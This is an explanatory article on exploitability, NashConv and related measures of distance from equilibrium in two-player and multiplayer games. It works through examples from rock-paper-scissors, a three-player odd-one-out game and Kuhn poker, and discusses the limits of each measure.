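# Exploitability metrics for multiplayer and general-sum games

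## What does exploitability guarantee in a two-player zero-sum game?

Exploitability measures how much a strategy loses to an opponent who plays perfectly against it. Researchers who build programs for poker and similar games use it to judge how good a strategy is, because it does not depend on which opponents the program happens to face. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, exploitability is a single number. A score of zero means that no opponent can expect to win more against the strategy than they could against optimal play. In games with more than two players, or where everyone can gain or lose together, several measures replace this single number. Each generalises some part of the two-player case and has a narrower meaning.

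### Games, strategies and equilibria

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a game much as it is defined today, as a set of players, a set of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of pure strategies. A pure strategy is a complete plan of action without randomness. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, such as playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. When players use mixed strategies, "payoff" means expected payoff, the average over all combinations of pure strategies, weighted by probability. A strategy profile is a list of strategies, one for each player.

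In a zero-sum game, the payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so with two players, whatever one wins the other loses. A game whose payoffs add up to some other constant is strategically the same, since one can subtract the constant. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), a widely used software library for research on games, uses the term "general-sum" for games with no constraint on the total.

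A player's best response is the strategy that earns them the most when everyone else's strategy is fixed. Their best-response gain is how much their payoff would rise if they alone switched to it. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which every player is playing a best response to the others, so all these gains are zero. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. Computers usually find only approximations, so researchers also use the ε-Nash (epsilon-Nash) equilibrium, a profile in which no player can gain more than ε by switching alone.

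Most games people play unfold over several moves. Game theorists represent them as trees, or extensive-form games, in which each node is a point where a player or chance acts, each branch is an action, and each leaf gives the payoffs. Information sets represent hidden information by grouping nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. In poker, positions that differ only in the opponent's cards belong to the same information set, so the player must act with the same probabilities in all of them. Information sets can also represent simultaneous moves. Lanctot and colleagues describe rock-paper-scissors as a game in which one player writes down a choice and puts the paper face down, and then the other does the same. The second player moves later but cannot tell which of three nodes they are at. A strategy in a tree assigns a probability distribution over actions to each information set,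 and the definitions of best response and equilibrium stay the same.

### The minimax theorem and exploitability

Suppose that player 1 has to announce a mixed strategy $x$ in advance, and that player 2 then picks the reply $y$ that leaves player 1 with the least. A careful player 1 would choose the strategy with the best worst case, known as a maximin strategy, and would secure $\max_x \min_y u_1(x,y)$, where $u_1$ is player 1's expected payoff. If player 2 had to announce first instead, player 1 would get $\min_y \max_x u_1(x,y)$. Replying to a known strategy can only help, so the second amount is at least as large as the first. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite two-player zero-sum game the two amounts are equal:

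$$\max_x \min_y u_1(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u_1(x,y) = v$$

This is the minimax theorem, where $v$ is the value of the game to player 1 and $-v$ is its value to player 2. A player with the right mixed strategy therefore loses nothing by revealing the probabilities, as long as the draw stays secret.

Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, proves that the maximin strategies and the equilibrium strategies are the same in these games. Suppose that, in some equilibrium, player 1 had another strategy with a better worst case. Player 2 is already playing a best response, which in a zero-sum game leaves player 1 with the least possible, so player 1 is getting exactly their worst-case payoff. Switching to the other strategy would then earn player 1 more, which contradicts the equilibrium. Conversely, suppose both players use maximin strategies. By the theorem, player 1 gets at least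 $v$ and player 2 at least $-v$. Since the payoffs sum to zero, each gets exactly that amount. Neither can gain by switching, because the opponent's strategy caps their payoff at that amount, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

Exploitability measures the distance from this ideal. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022), a paper on equilibrium-finding algorithms, defines it as the value of the game minus the worst-case payoff of the strategy:

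$$\text{exploitability}(x) = v - \min_y u_1(x,y)$$

Exploitability is never negative, because no strategy has a worst case better than $v$, and it is zero exactly when $x$ is an equilibrium strategy. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, notes that the term traditionally applies only to two-player zero-sum games, then extends it to multiplayer games.

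In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the loser of a round pays the winner 1, no one pays for a tie, and the value of the game is 0. One player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The middle columns show how much each of the player's choices contributes to the average payoff.

| Opponent always plays | Rock (1/2) | Paper (1/4) | Scissors (1/4) | Player's average per round |
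|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Paper | −0.50 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Scissors | +0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |

The player does worst against an opponent who always plays paper, losing 0.25 per round on average, so the exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25. Mixed replies don't need checking because each yields an average of the three rows, which cannot be lower than the lowest row. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, and one who chooses all three equally often has an exploitability of 0.

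The opponent in this example can also be exploited. "Always paper" is the best response to a player who favours rock, but it loses a full point per round to "always scissors". *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on programs that model their opponents, notes more generally that a best response can be highly exploitable when the model of the opponent is wrong.

### Self-play, regret and CFR

Programs for large games mostly learn by self-play, that is, by playing against copies of themselves. The standard family of methods in poker is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). Regret is how much better a player would have done over past play with some alternative. CFR tallies the regret for every action at every information set, and on the next round it chooses among the actions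 with positive regret in proportion to that regret. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that this drives each player's overall average regret towards zero. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret is below ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium. This is because the payoffs the players received cancel out when the two regrets are added, leaving the amount that best responses would win against the two average strategies. The guarantee applies to the average over all rounds because the strategies of individual rounds may never converge, as *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) explains.

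### What the number leaves out

In many games one seat is better than the other, and exploitability accounts for this by measuring from the value of the game. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) computed a near-perfect strategy for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They found that the dealer's seat is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind (the basic stake) per hand. A player in the other seat who loses 88 thousandths of a big blind per hand may therefore be making no mistakes.

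For most large games nobody knows the value beforehand. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, get round this by letting the players alternate seats. The values of the two seats are $v$ and $-v$, so they cancel, and exploitability becomes the average of what a best response wins from each seat. (This is half of NashConv, the sum of the two players' best-response gains.)

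The guarantee applies to average results, so luck can hide a small weakness for a very long time. Cepheus, the strategy that Bowling and colleagues computed, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. They imagined an opponent who plays the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Against a strategy with an exploitability of 1 on this scale, that opponent would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind. On that basis they called the game "essentially" solved. They also used the last strategy that their variant of CFR produced instead of the average one, because the average measured as more exploitable. A best-response calculation tests the finished strategy directly, so its result holds even if no theorem covers the training.

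Match results are a poor substitute for exploitability. Bowling and colleagues ran older poker programs against Cepheus and also computed what each would lose to a best response. The 2008 version of a program named Hyperborean lost 22.5 per hand to Cepheus, and the 2009 version lost 18.9, so the newer program looked slightly better. Against a best response, however, the 2008 version would lose 267 and the 2009 version 441. The latter is more than half of the 750 that a player would lose by folding every hand, according to Zinkevich and colleagues, and the match results did not reveal this weakness. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also measures exploitability because tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs that exploit those opponents' quirks.

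Low exploitability does not mean high winnings. The equal mixture in rock-paper-scissors breaks even against everybody, including someone who always plays rock. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) shows that, against a fixed weak opponent, an equilibrium player gives up at most the amount a best response would have won beyond the value of the game. Against the rock-heavy player above, that is 0.25 per round. Exploitability also does not separate strong players from weak ones when both have a serious weakness. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) compares a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, although the first is much better at chess.

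### Why zero works as a certificate

Within those limits, zero exploitability is a strong guarantee. Brown and Sandholm (2019) state in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* that a player who uses an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the seats are equal or the players alternate seats. Three properties of two-player zero-sum games support this guarantee.

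**Every equilibrium strategy secures the same value.** Schmid shows that a two-player zero-sum game has either exactly one equilibrium or infinitely many, and these may involve quite different play. But as Nash observed in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), any two equilibria of such a game give the players the same expected payoffs. This gives exploitability a fixed reference point. It also means that a player can use whichever equilibrium strategy an algorithm finds.

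**Equilibrium strategies computed separately still form an equilibrium when combined.** If the pairs $(a, b)$ and $(a', b')$ are both equilibria, then so are $(a, b')$ and $(a', b)$. Nash called this interchangeability and noted that two-person zero-sum games always have it. It holds because equilibrium strategies in these games are the maximin strategies, and a strategy's worst case does not depend on which opposing strategy it was computed with. Two laboratories can therefore solve the game independently, and one's strategy for the first player will be in equilibrium with the other's strategy for the second. When approximate solutions are combined, their errors add. If the two strategies have exploitabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, neither player can gain more than 0.3 by switching. Interchangeability is why one player's strategy can be called an "equilibrium strategy". *Anticipatory Fictitious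 Play* points out that in other games the word "equilibrium" normally applies only to a full set of strategies, one per player.

**The opponent's gain is exactly the player's loss.** A best response maximises the opponent's own payoff, so in a zero-sum game it is also the worst reply for the player. One best-response calculation for each seat therefore gives the player's worst-case payoff against any opponent, whatever that opponent knows or wants. The calculation is also simpler than solving the game because, as Timbers and colleagues note, fixing one side's strategy leaves the other side with an ordinary single-player problem.

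None of these properties holds in general for games with more than two players or games whose players' payoffs are not opposed. The two cases are closely related because, as Schmid points out, any game whose payoffs do not sum to zero becomes zero-sum if one adds a dummy player who has no moves and whose payoff offsets the total of the others. A three-player zero-sum game can therefore give two of its players every reason to help each other. By Nash's theorem, such games still have equilibria, but a player who adopts an equilibrium strategy no longer gets the guarantee it would provide in a two-player zero-sum game.

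## What does NashConv measure, and how does it differ from the largest single gain?

With three or more players, there is in general no fixed value from which to measure how good a single strategy is. Researchers therefore usually assess the whole profile, using every player's best-response gain. If $\sigma$ is the profile and $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for everyone's strategies except player $i$'s, player $i$'s best-response gain is

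$$\delta_i(\sigma) = \max_{\sigma_i'} u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)$$

The gain is never negative, because a player can always keep their current strategy. A profile for $n$ players has $n$ such gains, and there are several ways to combine them into one number.

NashConv is their sum:

$$\text{NashConv}(\sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i(\sigma)$$

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used this formula to evaluate training methods in two- and three-player Leduc poker, a small poker game with a six-card deck. They also measured how much each method won against a set of fixed opponents. Neural Fictitious Self-Play, an older method, ended up with the lower NashConv, but their own methods won more against these opponents.

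Other researchers use the largest of the $n$ gains. Li and Huang (2026) point out in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* that this is the smallest ε for which the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium. A third option is the per-player average, NashConv divided by $n$.

The sum and the largest gain limit each other:

$$\max_i \delta_i(\sigma) \;\le\; \text{NashConv}(\sigma) \;\le\; n \cdot \max_i \delta_i(\sigma)$$

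The left-hand inequality holds because the other players' gains cannot be negative, and the right-hand one holds because no gain exceeds the largest. For example, if a three-player profile has a NashConv of 0.06, no player can gain more than 0.06 by switching, and at least one can gain 0.02 or more. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) uses the left-hand inequality in a proof to bound the largest gain by the sum. The two inequalities also imply that the sum, the average and the largest gain are zero in exactly the same profiles, the Nash equilibria.

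### The odd-one-out game

The differences are easier to see in a small game where three players each choose heads or tails at the same time. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of the others. If all three match, nobody pays. The game is zero-sum, since every payment goes from one player to another.

Suppose players 1 and 2 choose heads and player 3 chooses tails. Player 3 pays 2 and could avoid this by switching to heads, so player 3's gain is 2. Player 1 receives 1 and would still receive 1 after switching to tails, because player 2 would then be the odd one out. Player 1's gain is therefore 0, and by the same reasoning so is player 2's.

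Everyone choosing heads is an equilibrium, because anyone who switched would lose 2. Everyone choosing tails is an equilibrium for the same reason. The players are also in equilibrium when each tosses a fair coin. A player who chooses heads then gets 0 a quarter of the time, when both others choose heads, loses 2 a quarter of the time, when both choose tails, and gets 1 half the time, when the others split. The average is 0, and by symmetry tails also averages 0, so no one gains by switching.

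The three profiles above are the only equilibria. If the other two players choose heads with probabilities $q$ and $r$, heads earns a player $2(q + r - 1)$ more than tails. Each player therefore does best by choosing the side the others favour, and will mix only if $q + r = 1$. Checking each combination of pure and mixed strategies against these conditions rules out every other profile.

Now suppose that everyone chooses heads three-quarters of the time. Each player averages 0, because the payments cancel and all three are in the same position. A player who switched to always choosing heads would receive 1 when the others split (probability 3/8) and lose 2 when both chose tails (probability 1/16), for an average of 0.25 per round.

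| Profile | Gains | NashConv | Average | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads, or all tails | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone tosses a fair coin | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads, heads, tails | 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Everyone chooses heads with probability 3/4 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last two rows show the extremes the inequality allows. NashConv equals the largest gain when only one player can improve, and it is $n$ times the largest gain when all $n$ players can improve by the same amount.

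The last row also shows why the players could not actually collect the amount NashConv measures. Each could gain 0.25 by switching to heads, but only if the other two kept their strategies. If all three switched, they would always match and nobody would receive anything. Because each deviation is measured against the same fixed profile, one player's best deviation does not depend on anyone else's. *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond* (2022) uses this to simplify the calculation, since each best deviation can be found separately.

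### What "exploitability" refers to in different papers

In a two-player zero-sum game, NashConv has a simple relationship to exploitability. If player 1 uses $x$ and player 2 uses $y$, the payoffs they currently receive cancel when the two gains are added, which leaves

$$\text{NashConv}(x,y) = \max_{x'} u_1(x',y) - \min_{y'} u_1(x,y') = \text{exploitability}(x) + \text{exploitability}(y)$$

*ApproxED* (2023), a paper on finding equilibria with learned best responses, notes that this quantity also goes by the name "duality gap".

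A player's best-response gain can differ from their exploitability, even though the totals agree. Suppose the rock-heavy player from the previous section, with an exploitability of 0.25, faces an opponent who always plays paper, with an exploitability of 1. By switching to scissors, the first player would go from losing 0.25 per round to winning 1, a gain of 1.25. The opponent's gain is 0. The gains and the exploitabilities both add up to 1.25, but the opponent has the more exploitable strategy despite having nothing to gain. A best-response gain therefore does not measure how much a player stands to lose if others change their play.

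Since the sum, the average and the maximum all resemble exploitability in some way, researchers have used the word for each of them.

| Source | What "exploitability" means | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Lanctot and colleagues, 2017 | Sum of the gains, with two players | NashConv for the sum with any number of players |
| *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond* | Sum | Nikaido-Isoda potential function |
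| Lanctot and colleagues, 2019 (OpenSpiel) | Average, in two-player constant-sum games | NashConv for the sum |
| *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* | Average | |
| *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* | Largest gain | |
| Ganzfried | Largest gain | NashD or "sum gap" for the sum |
| Li and Huang | What an adversary gains by best-responding, in two-player zero-sum games | "Best-response gap" for the largest gain |

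Usage can vary even within a paper. The 2017 paper by Lanctot and colleagues reserves "exploitability" for two players in its text, but uses the word on a figure that includes three-player results. Ganzfried reaches the largest gain from the two-player case, where one can define the exploitability of a profile as the larger of the two strategies' exploitabilities. That number differs slightly from the largest gain. For the rock-heavy player and the paper player, it is 1, while the largest gain is 1.25.

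Published scores may therefore not be comparable. When everyone in the odd-one-out game chooses heads three-quarters of the time, the profile has an "exploitability" of 0.75 if the word means the sum and 0.25 if it means the average or the maximum. For heads, heads, tails, the sum and the maximum are both 2 and the average is 0.67. Walton and Lisy (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, ran into this problem when they tried to reproduce published results for two-player poker. Some of the original papers gave exploitability and others NashConv, sometimes in thousandths of a big blind per hand, so Walton and Lisy used the average for all of them. Readers can convert between the sum and the average if they know the number of players, but they can't work out the largest gain from the sum unless the paper also lists the individual gains.

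### What each number leaves out

Suppose that three players' gains are 0.3, 0 and 0 in one profile and 0.1 each in another. NashConv is 0.3 and the average gain is 0.1 for both profiles, but one player in the first can gain three times as much by switching as anyone in the second. The largest gain distinguishes these two profiles, but it doesn't show how many players can gain. It is 0.3 whether one player can gain that much or all three can, while NashConv is 0.3 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Listing all the gains avoids both problems and requires no extra computation, since they have to be calculated anyway.

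Li and Huang give an example in which the choice of measure changes how an update is judged. They study whether subgame resolving, in which a program refines a precomputed strategy during play, makes the profile worse. Their example is a two-player zero-sum game. Player 1 can end the game immediately and take 1 from player 2, or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 can either end the game with no gain for either player or take 1 from player 1.

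In the original profile, player 1 continues and player 2 calls it even. Player 1 could gain 1 by ending the game, and player 2 could gain 1 by taking the money. The program then improves player 2's strategy so that player 2 takes the money and has nothing left to gain. Player 1 now loses 1 but could win 1 by ending the game, so player 1's gain is 2.

| | Player 1's gain | Player 2's gain | NashConv | Average | Largest gain |
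|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| After the update | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The update doubles the largest gain but leaves NashConv and the average unchanged. Li and Huang use the largest gain because they want a guarantee that covers every player, and the sum can stay the same while one player's incentive to switch strategies doubles.

There is a case for the sum here, though, because neither strategy has become more exploitable. Player 2's exploitability is zero before and after, because player 1 can end the game and collect 1 whatever player 2 intends to do. Player 1's decision to continue has an exploitability of 2 throughout, since it risks losing 1 in a game that is worth 1 to player 1. The only change is that player 2 now profits from a mistake player 1 was already making. In a two-player zero-sum game, NashConv is the sum of the exploitabilities,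 so it should stay the same. With more players, this interpretation does not hold in general, and the case for the largest gain is stronger.

The best number to report may also differ from the best number for an algorithm to minimise. Ganzfried tested this in three-player Kuhn poker, a simple form of poker with one card per player and a single round of betting, using a five-card deck. The algorithm adjusted the players' strategies to reduce either the sum of their gains or the largest gain. After 20,000 steps, the largest gain was 0.0016 when the algorithm minimised the sum and 0.0236 when it minimised the largest gain directly. Ganzfried attributes this to the sum being the smoother function. The largest gain depends only on the player who currently has the most to gain, so the direction of improvement can change abruptly when a different player has the most to gain. This comparison covers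 only one small game, but it shows that a paper can sensibly optimise one measure and judge the result by another.

### Payoff scales

All of these measures are in units of payoff, and in a general-sum game the choice of units is partly arbitrary. Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten doesn't change how that player ranks strategies, so the best responses and equilibria stay the same, but the player's gain becomes ten times as large. For example, when everyone in the odd-one-out game chooses heads three-quarters of the time, each player's gain is 0.25. Multiplying player 3's payoffs by ten raises that player's gain to 2.5, so NashConv rises from 0.75 to 3 and the largest gain from 0.25 to 2.5.

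Rescaling one player's payoffs can reverse a comparison between two profiles. Suppose the three players' gains are 0.3, 0 and 0 in profile A and 0, 0 and 0.1 in profile B. B looks better on every measure. If player 3's payoffs are multiplied by ten, B's gains become 0, 0 and 1, and A looks better. The choice of scale affects every score except zero.

Poker largely avoids this problem because everyone plays for the same chips. If only one player's payoffs were multiplied, the chips lost would no longer equal the chips won. Papers still have to state the unit, because 0.02 antes and 0.02 big blinds can be quite different amounts. Li and Huang measure payoffs in antes, the compulsory stake each player puts in at the start of a hand, and count an update as harmful if it raises the largest gain by more than 0.02 antes.

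In many general-sum games, the players' payoffs have no common unit. If two companies negotiate and one cares about the price while the other cares about the delivery date, someone has to decide how many days are worth one unit of payoff, and NashConv depends on that decision. The result is hard to interpret unless the paper gives the payoff scale. One remedy is to divide each player's gain by the difference between that player's best and worst possible payoffs, which removes the arbitrary units and puts every gain between 0 and 1. However, this can make gains look tiny if the game has an extreme outcome that rarely occurs.

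Comparisons across games raise the same difficulty. *Modular Discovery* tests search algorithms on more than 400 games. Because games with large payoffs would dominate an average of raw scores, the paper ranks the algorithms within each game and then combines the rankings.

### A small gap can be far from any equilibrium

Lanctot and colleagues wrote in 2017 that NashConv can be interpreted as a distance from a Nash equilibrium. This distance is in terms of payoffs, since NashConv measures how much the players could still gain. It does not measure how much their strategies differ from those of an equilibrium.

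In one example game, each player chooses between two actions, A and B. A gives the player a payoff of 1 and B gives 0.999, whatever the others do. In the only equilibrium, everyone always plays A. If everyone always plays B instead, nobody can gain more than 0.001 by switching, but the profile is as far from the equilibrium as possible because no player ever plays A.

In this game, the gap has to be very small before it implies anything about the strategies. A player who chooses B with probability $d$ has a gain of $0.001d$, so a largest gain of 0.00001 means that no one plays B more than 1% of the time. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, show that for every two-player game and every desired distance, there is an ε small enough that all ε-Nash equilibria lie within that distance of a true equilibrium. The number of digits needed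 to write this ε grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the precision required.

With three or more players, the required ε can be too small to be useful in practice. In the conference version of the same work, Etessami and Yannakakis state that for every $n$ there is a four-player game, whose description grows in proportion to $n$, with an ε-Nash equilibrium at distance 1 from every true equilibrium. The ε in this game is about $1/2^{2^n}$ (up to a constant factor in the upper exponent). Distance here means the largest difference in the probability of any action, so 1 is the maximum. For three players, the distance can be almost 1. When $n$ is 10, $1/2^{2^n}$ is less than $10^{-308}$, far below any gap that a computer experiment would report.

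This difference arises because an action's payoff in a three-player game can depend on the product of two opponents' probabilities, while in a two-player game it is a weighted sum of one opponent's probabilities. A three-player game can therefore link its players' choices so that each equilibrium probability in a sequence is the square of the one before. Starting from one half, $n$ squarings give $1/2^{2^n}$. If the right choice between two actions depends on a number this small, a player who chooses wrongly loses almost nothing, even though they are playing the opposite of the equilibrium strategy.

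Etessami and Yannakakis compare this to a physical system that is only slightly off balance but far from its resting point. They also show that finding a profile near a true equilibrium is very hard. For three players, even estimating a single equilibrium probability to within any fixed error below one half is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which asks whether a sum of square roots is at most a given whole number. When they wrote, computer scientists had been trying since the 1970s to show that the square-root sum problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

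A small gap is still meaningful. Etessami and Yannakakis note that an ε-Nash equilibrium is of interest in its own right, because players have little incentive to leave it. Any profile close enough to an equilibrium also has a small gap, but a small gap does not show that an agent plays roughly the equilibrium strategy.

The gap also does not identify which equilibrium a profile is close to. In the odd-one-out game, if everyone chooses heads with probability 0.51, each player's gain is 0.0196, and the profile is close to the equilibrium in which everyone tosses a fair coin. If everyone chooses heads with probability 0.99, each player's gain is again 0.0196, but the profile is close to the all-heads equilibrium. Halfway between these equilibria, at a probability of 0.75, NashConv rises to 0.75. An algorithm that only reduces the gap could therefore end up at either equilibrium, depending on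 which side of this midpoint it starts.

Two-player constant-sum games have no such hump. *ApproxED* proves that the gap in these games is a convex function of the profile, so between any two profiles it never rises above the straight line connecting its values at those profiles. It must therefore be zero halfway between two equilibria. The paper proves the same for constant-sum polymatrix games, in which each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games. In other multiplayer games, it can matter a great deal which equilibrium each player's strategy comes from.

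## Why does a zero gap not protect an individual player?

A NashConv of zero means that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but it does not guarantee a player any minimum payoff if the others change theirs. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum whatever the opponent does. In games with three or more players, someone who keeps to an equilibrium strategy can lose heavily if the opponents are playing a different equilibrium, or if two of them change their strategies together.

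### Equilibria that don't fit together

In the odd-one-out game, a player who has learned the equilibrium in which everyone chooses tails may meet two players who have learned the one in which everyone chooses heads. The first player then loses 2 every round, although all three are using exact equilibrium strategies. NashConv was zero in the profiles they learned but is 2 in the profile they now play. A player who tosses a coin, as in the game's third equilibrium, would lose 1 per round on average to the same two opponents.

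Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem, and it can arise even when all players want the same thing. In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, MacQueen and Wright (2023) give the example of two players who each choose *a* or *b* and get 1 each if they match and 0 otherwise. If one learned in self-play to choose *a* and the other learned *b*, both get 0. MacQueen and Wright add, citing Lanctot et al. (2017), that programs from two training runs that differ only in their random seed can do much worse together than with their own training partners.

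Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many, one for each rotation of the ring. If three players each pick one of these arrangements at random and go to their own place in it, their positions are independent. A player's distance to each rival is then equally likely to be anything up to half the ring, so the nearer rival is on average a sixth of the ring away, compared with a third in equilibrium. Facebook AI (2019) concluded that a player in such games can lose even with an exact equilibrium strategy.

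The same thing happens in poker. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, study three-player Kuhn poker, which uses a four-card deck. Each player puts in one chip and can bet one more, and the highest card among the players who have not folded wins. They ran a variant of CFR with different random seeds, compared the solutions, and used them to work out a family of equilibria by hand.

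In every member of the family, player 1 begins by checking, which means passing without a bet. Player 2 then has some freedom in how often to bet with the two lowest cards. If β is the larger of these two betting probabilities, it can be anything from 0 to 1/4. The choice of β has the following effect on the average number of chips won per hand:

| Player 2's choice | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
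|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | −1/48 | −1/48 | +1/24 |
| β = 1/4 | −1/32 | −1/48 | +5/96 |

Player 2 can therefore move up to 1/96 of a chip per hand from player 1 to player 3 without gaining or losing anything. That is a small amount, but it increases player 1's loss by half. All the players remain in equilibrium, and player 1 has no defence within the family, because player 1's strategy is the same in all its members. Billingham (2017), in *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, found that in an even smaller poker game, one player can similarly transfer profit between the other two at no personal cost when the pot is large enough.

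Player 2 can also lose more if the players' strategies come from different members of the family. In some members, player 2 calls one time in eight with the second-lowest card after player 3 has bet and player 1 has folded. This call breaks even against a player 3 who bets half the time with the lowest card. In other members, player 3 never bets with the lowest card, so the call always loses. If player 2 uses a strategy with the call and player 3 uses one without the bluff, player 2 loses 1/32 of a chip per hand instead of 1/48. This combination is not an equilibrium, because player 2 would do better by not making this call.

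Szafron and colleagues also worked out which strategies avoid this. Player 2 can guarantee the usual −1/48 by betting equally often with the two lowest cards, and player 3 can guarantee at least 1/24 by never betting with the lowest. Both guarantees assume that the other players use strategies from the family. So equilibrium strategies for the same seat can differ in how safe they are, even though every profile they come from has a NashConv of zero.

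### Opponents who change together

When everyone in the odd-one-out game tosses a coin, a player who is the only one to switch to heads still averages 0. But if players 2 and 3 both switch to heads, player 1 matches them half the time and loses 2 the other half, for an average loss of 1 per round, which the other two share. NashConv is zero when all three toss coins because it measures only what each player could gain by switching alone.

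How much player 1 can lose depends on who commits first. Suppose player 1 announces a probability $p$ of choosing heads, and the others then choose their replies. Player 1 loses $2p$ on average if both choose tails and $2(1-p)$ if both choose heads. The larger of these losses is at least 1 for every $p$, so the best average payoff player 1 can guarantee is −1, by tossing a fair coin.

Now suppose that the opponents have to commit first, choosing heads with probabilities $q$ and $r$, and that they randomise independently. If player 1 replies with tails, player 1 receives 1 when the opponents split and pays 2 when both choose heads. The average is

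$$q + r - 2qr - 2qr = q + r - 4qr \;\ge\; (q+r)(1-q-r)$$

where the inequality holds because $4qr$ is never more than $(q+r)^2$. The right-hand side is not negative as long as $q + r \le 1$. If $q + r$ is greater than 1, the same argument with heads and tails swapped shows that heads does not lose on average. So player 1 always has a reply that earns at least 0. The opponents can hold player 1 to exactly 0, for example by both choosing heads. This gives

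$$\max_{\sigma_1} \min_{\sigma_2,\sigma_3} u_1 = -1 \;<\; 0 = \min_{\sigma_2,\sigma_3} \max_{\sigma_1} u_1$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, the two sides would be equal by the minimax theorem. Here they differ by 1, and no single number is the value of the game to player 1. Player 1's average payoff is 0 in all three equilibria, but no strategy guarantees player 1 more than −1.

The difference arises because the opponents cannot coordinate their randomness. Suppose instead that they share a coin that player 1 cannot see, and both choose heads or both choose tails depending on how it lands. Player 1 then loses 1 per round on average with either choice, even knowing the plan. Two opponents with such a signal are in effect one player with four actions, so the minimax theorem applies again, and the value of the game to player 1 is −1.

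| Who commits first | Player 1's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Player 1 | −1 |
| The opponents, randomising independently | 0 |
| The opponents, with a shared random signal | −1 |

The difference can grow with team size. *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2017) calculates how much a team can gain by committing last in a game between two teams of $k$ players, where teammates have the same payoff but cannot coordinate their randomness. With two actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1, the gain can be as large as $2(1 - 2^{1-k})$. This is zero for one player against one, 1 for teams of two, and 1.5 for teams of three. It approaches 2, the whole range of payoffs, as the teams grow.

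### Vulnerability

MacQueen and Wright propose a measure of what a player stands to lose when the others change their play. The vulnerability of player $i$ in a profile $\sigma$ is

$$\text{Vul}_i(\sigma, S'_{-i}) = u_i(\sigma) - \min_{\sigma'_{-i} \in S'_{-i}} u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma'_{-i})$$

where $S'_{-i}$ is the set of strategies that the other players might use. Player $i$ keeps the same strategy throughout. MacQueen and Wright assume that the others cannot correlate their choices. If the set contains every possible strategy, this assumption makes no difference, since some combination of pure strategies is always among the worst replies to a fixed strategy.

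In a two-player zero-sum game, vulnerability equals exploitability plus whatever the profile pays the player above the value of the game, so both are zero in equilibrium. In the odd-one-out game, if the opponents may do anything, player 1's results are as follows:

| Profile | NashConv | Player 1's payoff | Player 1's worst case | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses heads | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
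| Everyone chooses heads with probability 3/4 | 0.75 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Everyone tosses a fair coin | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The middle profile is the only one that isn't an equilibrium, yet it leaves player 1 less vulnerable than the all-heads equilibrium. An algorithm that moved the players from the middle row to the top row would reduce NashConv to zero but raise every player's vulnerability by a third.

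A player can also have low vulnerability while playing badly. A player who chooses tails while the other two choose heads is already losing 2, the most any player can lose, and so has a vulnerability of zero. Vulnerability needs to be read together with the player's starting payoff.

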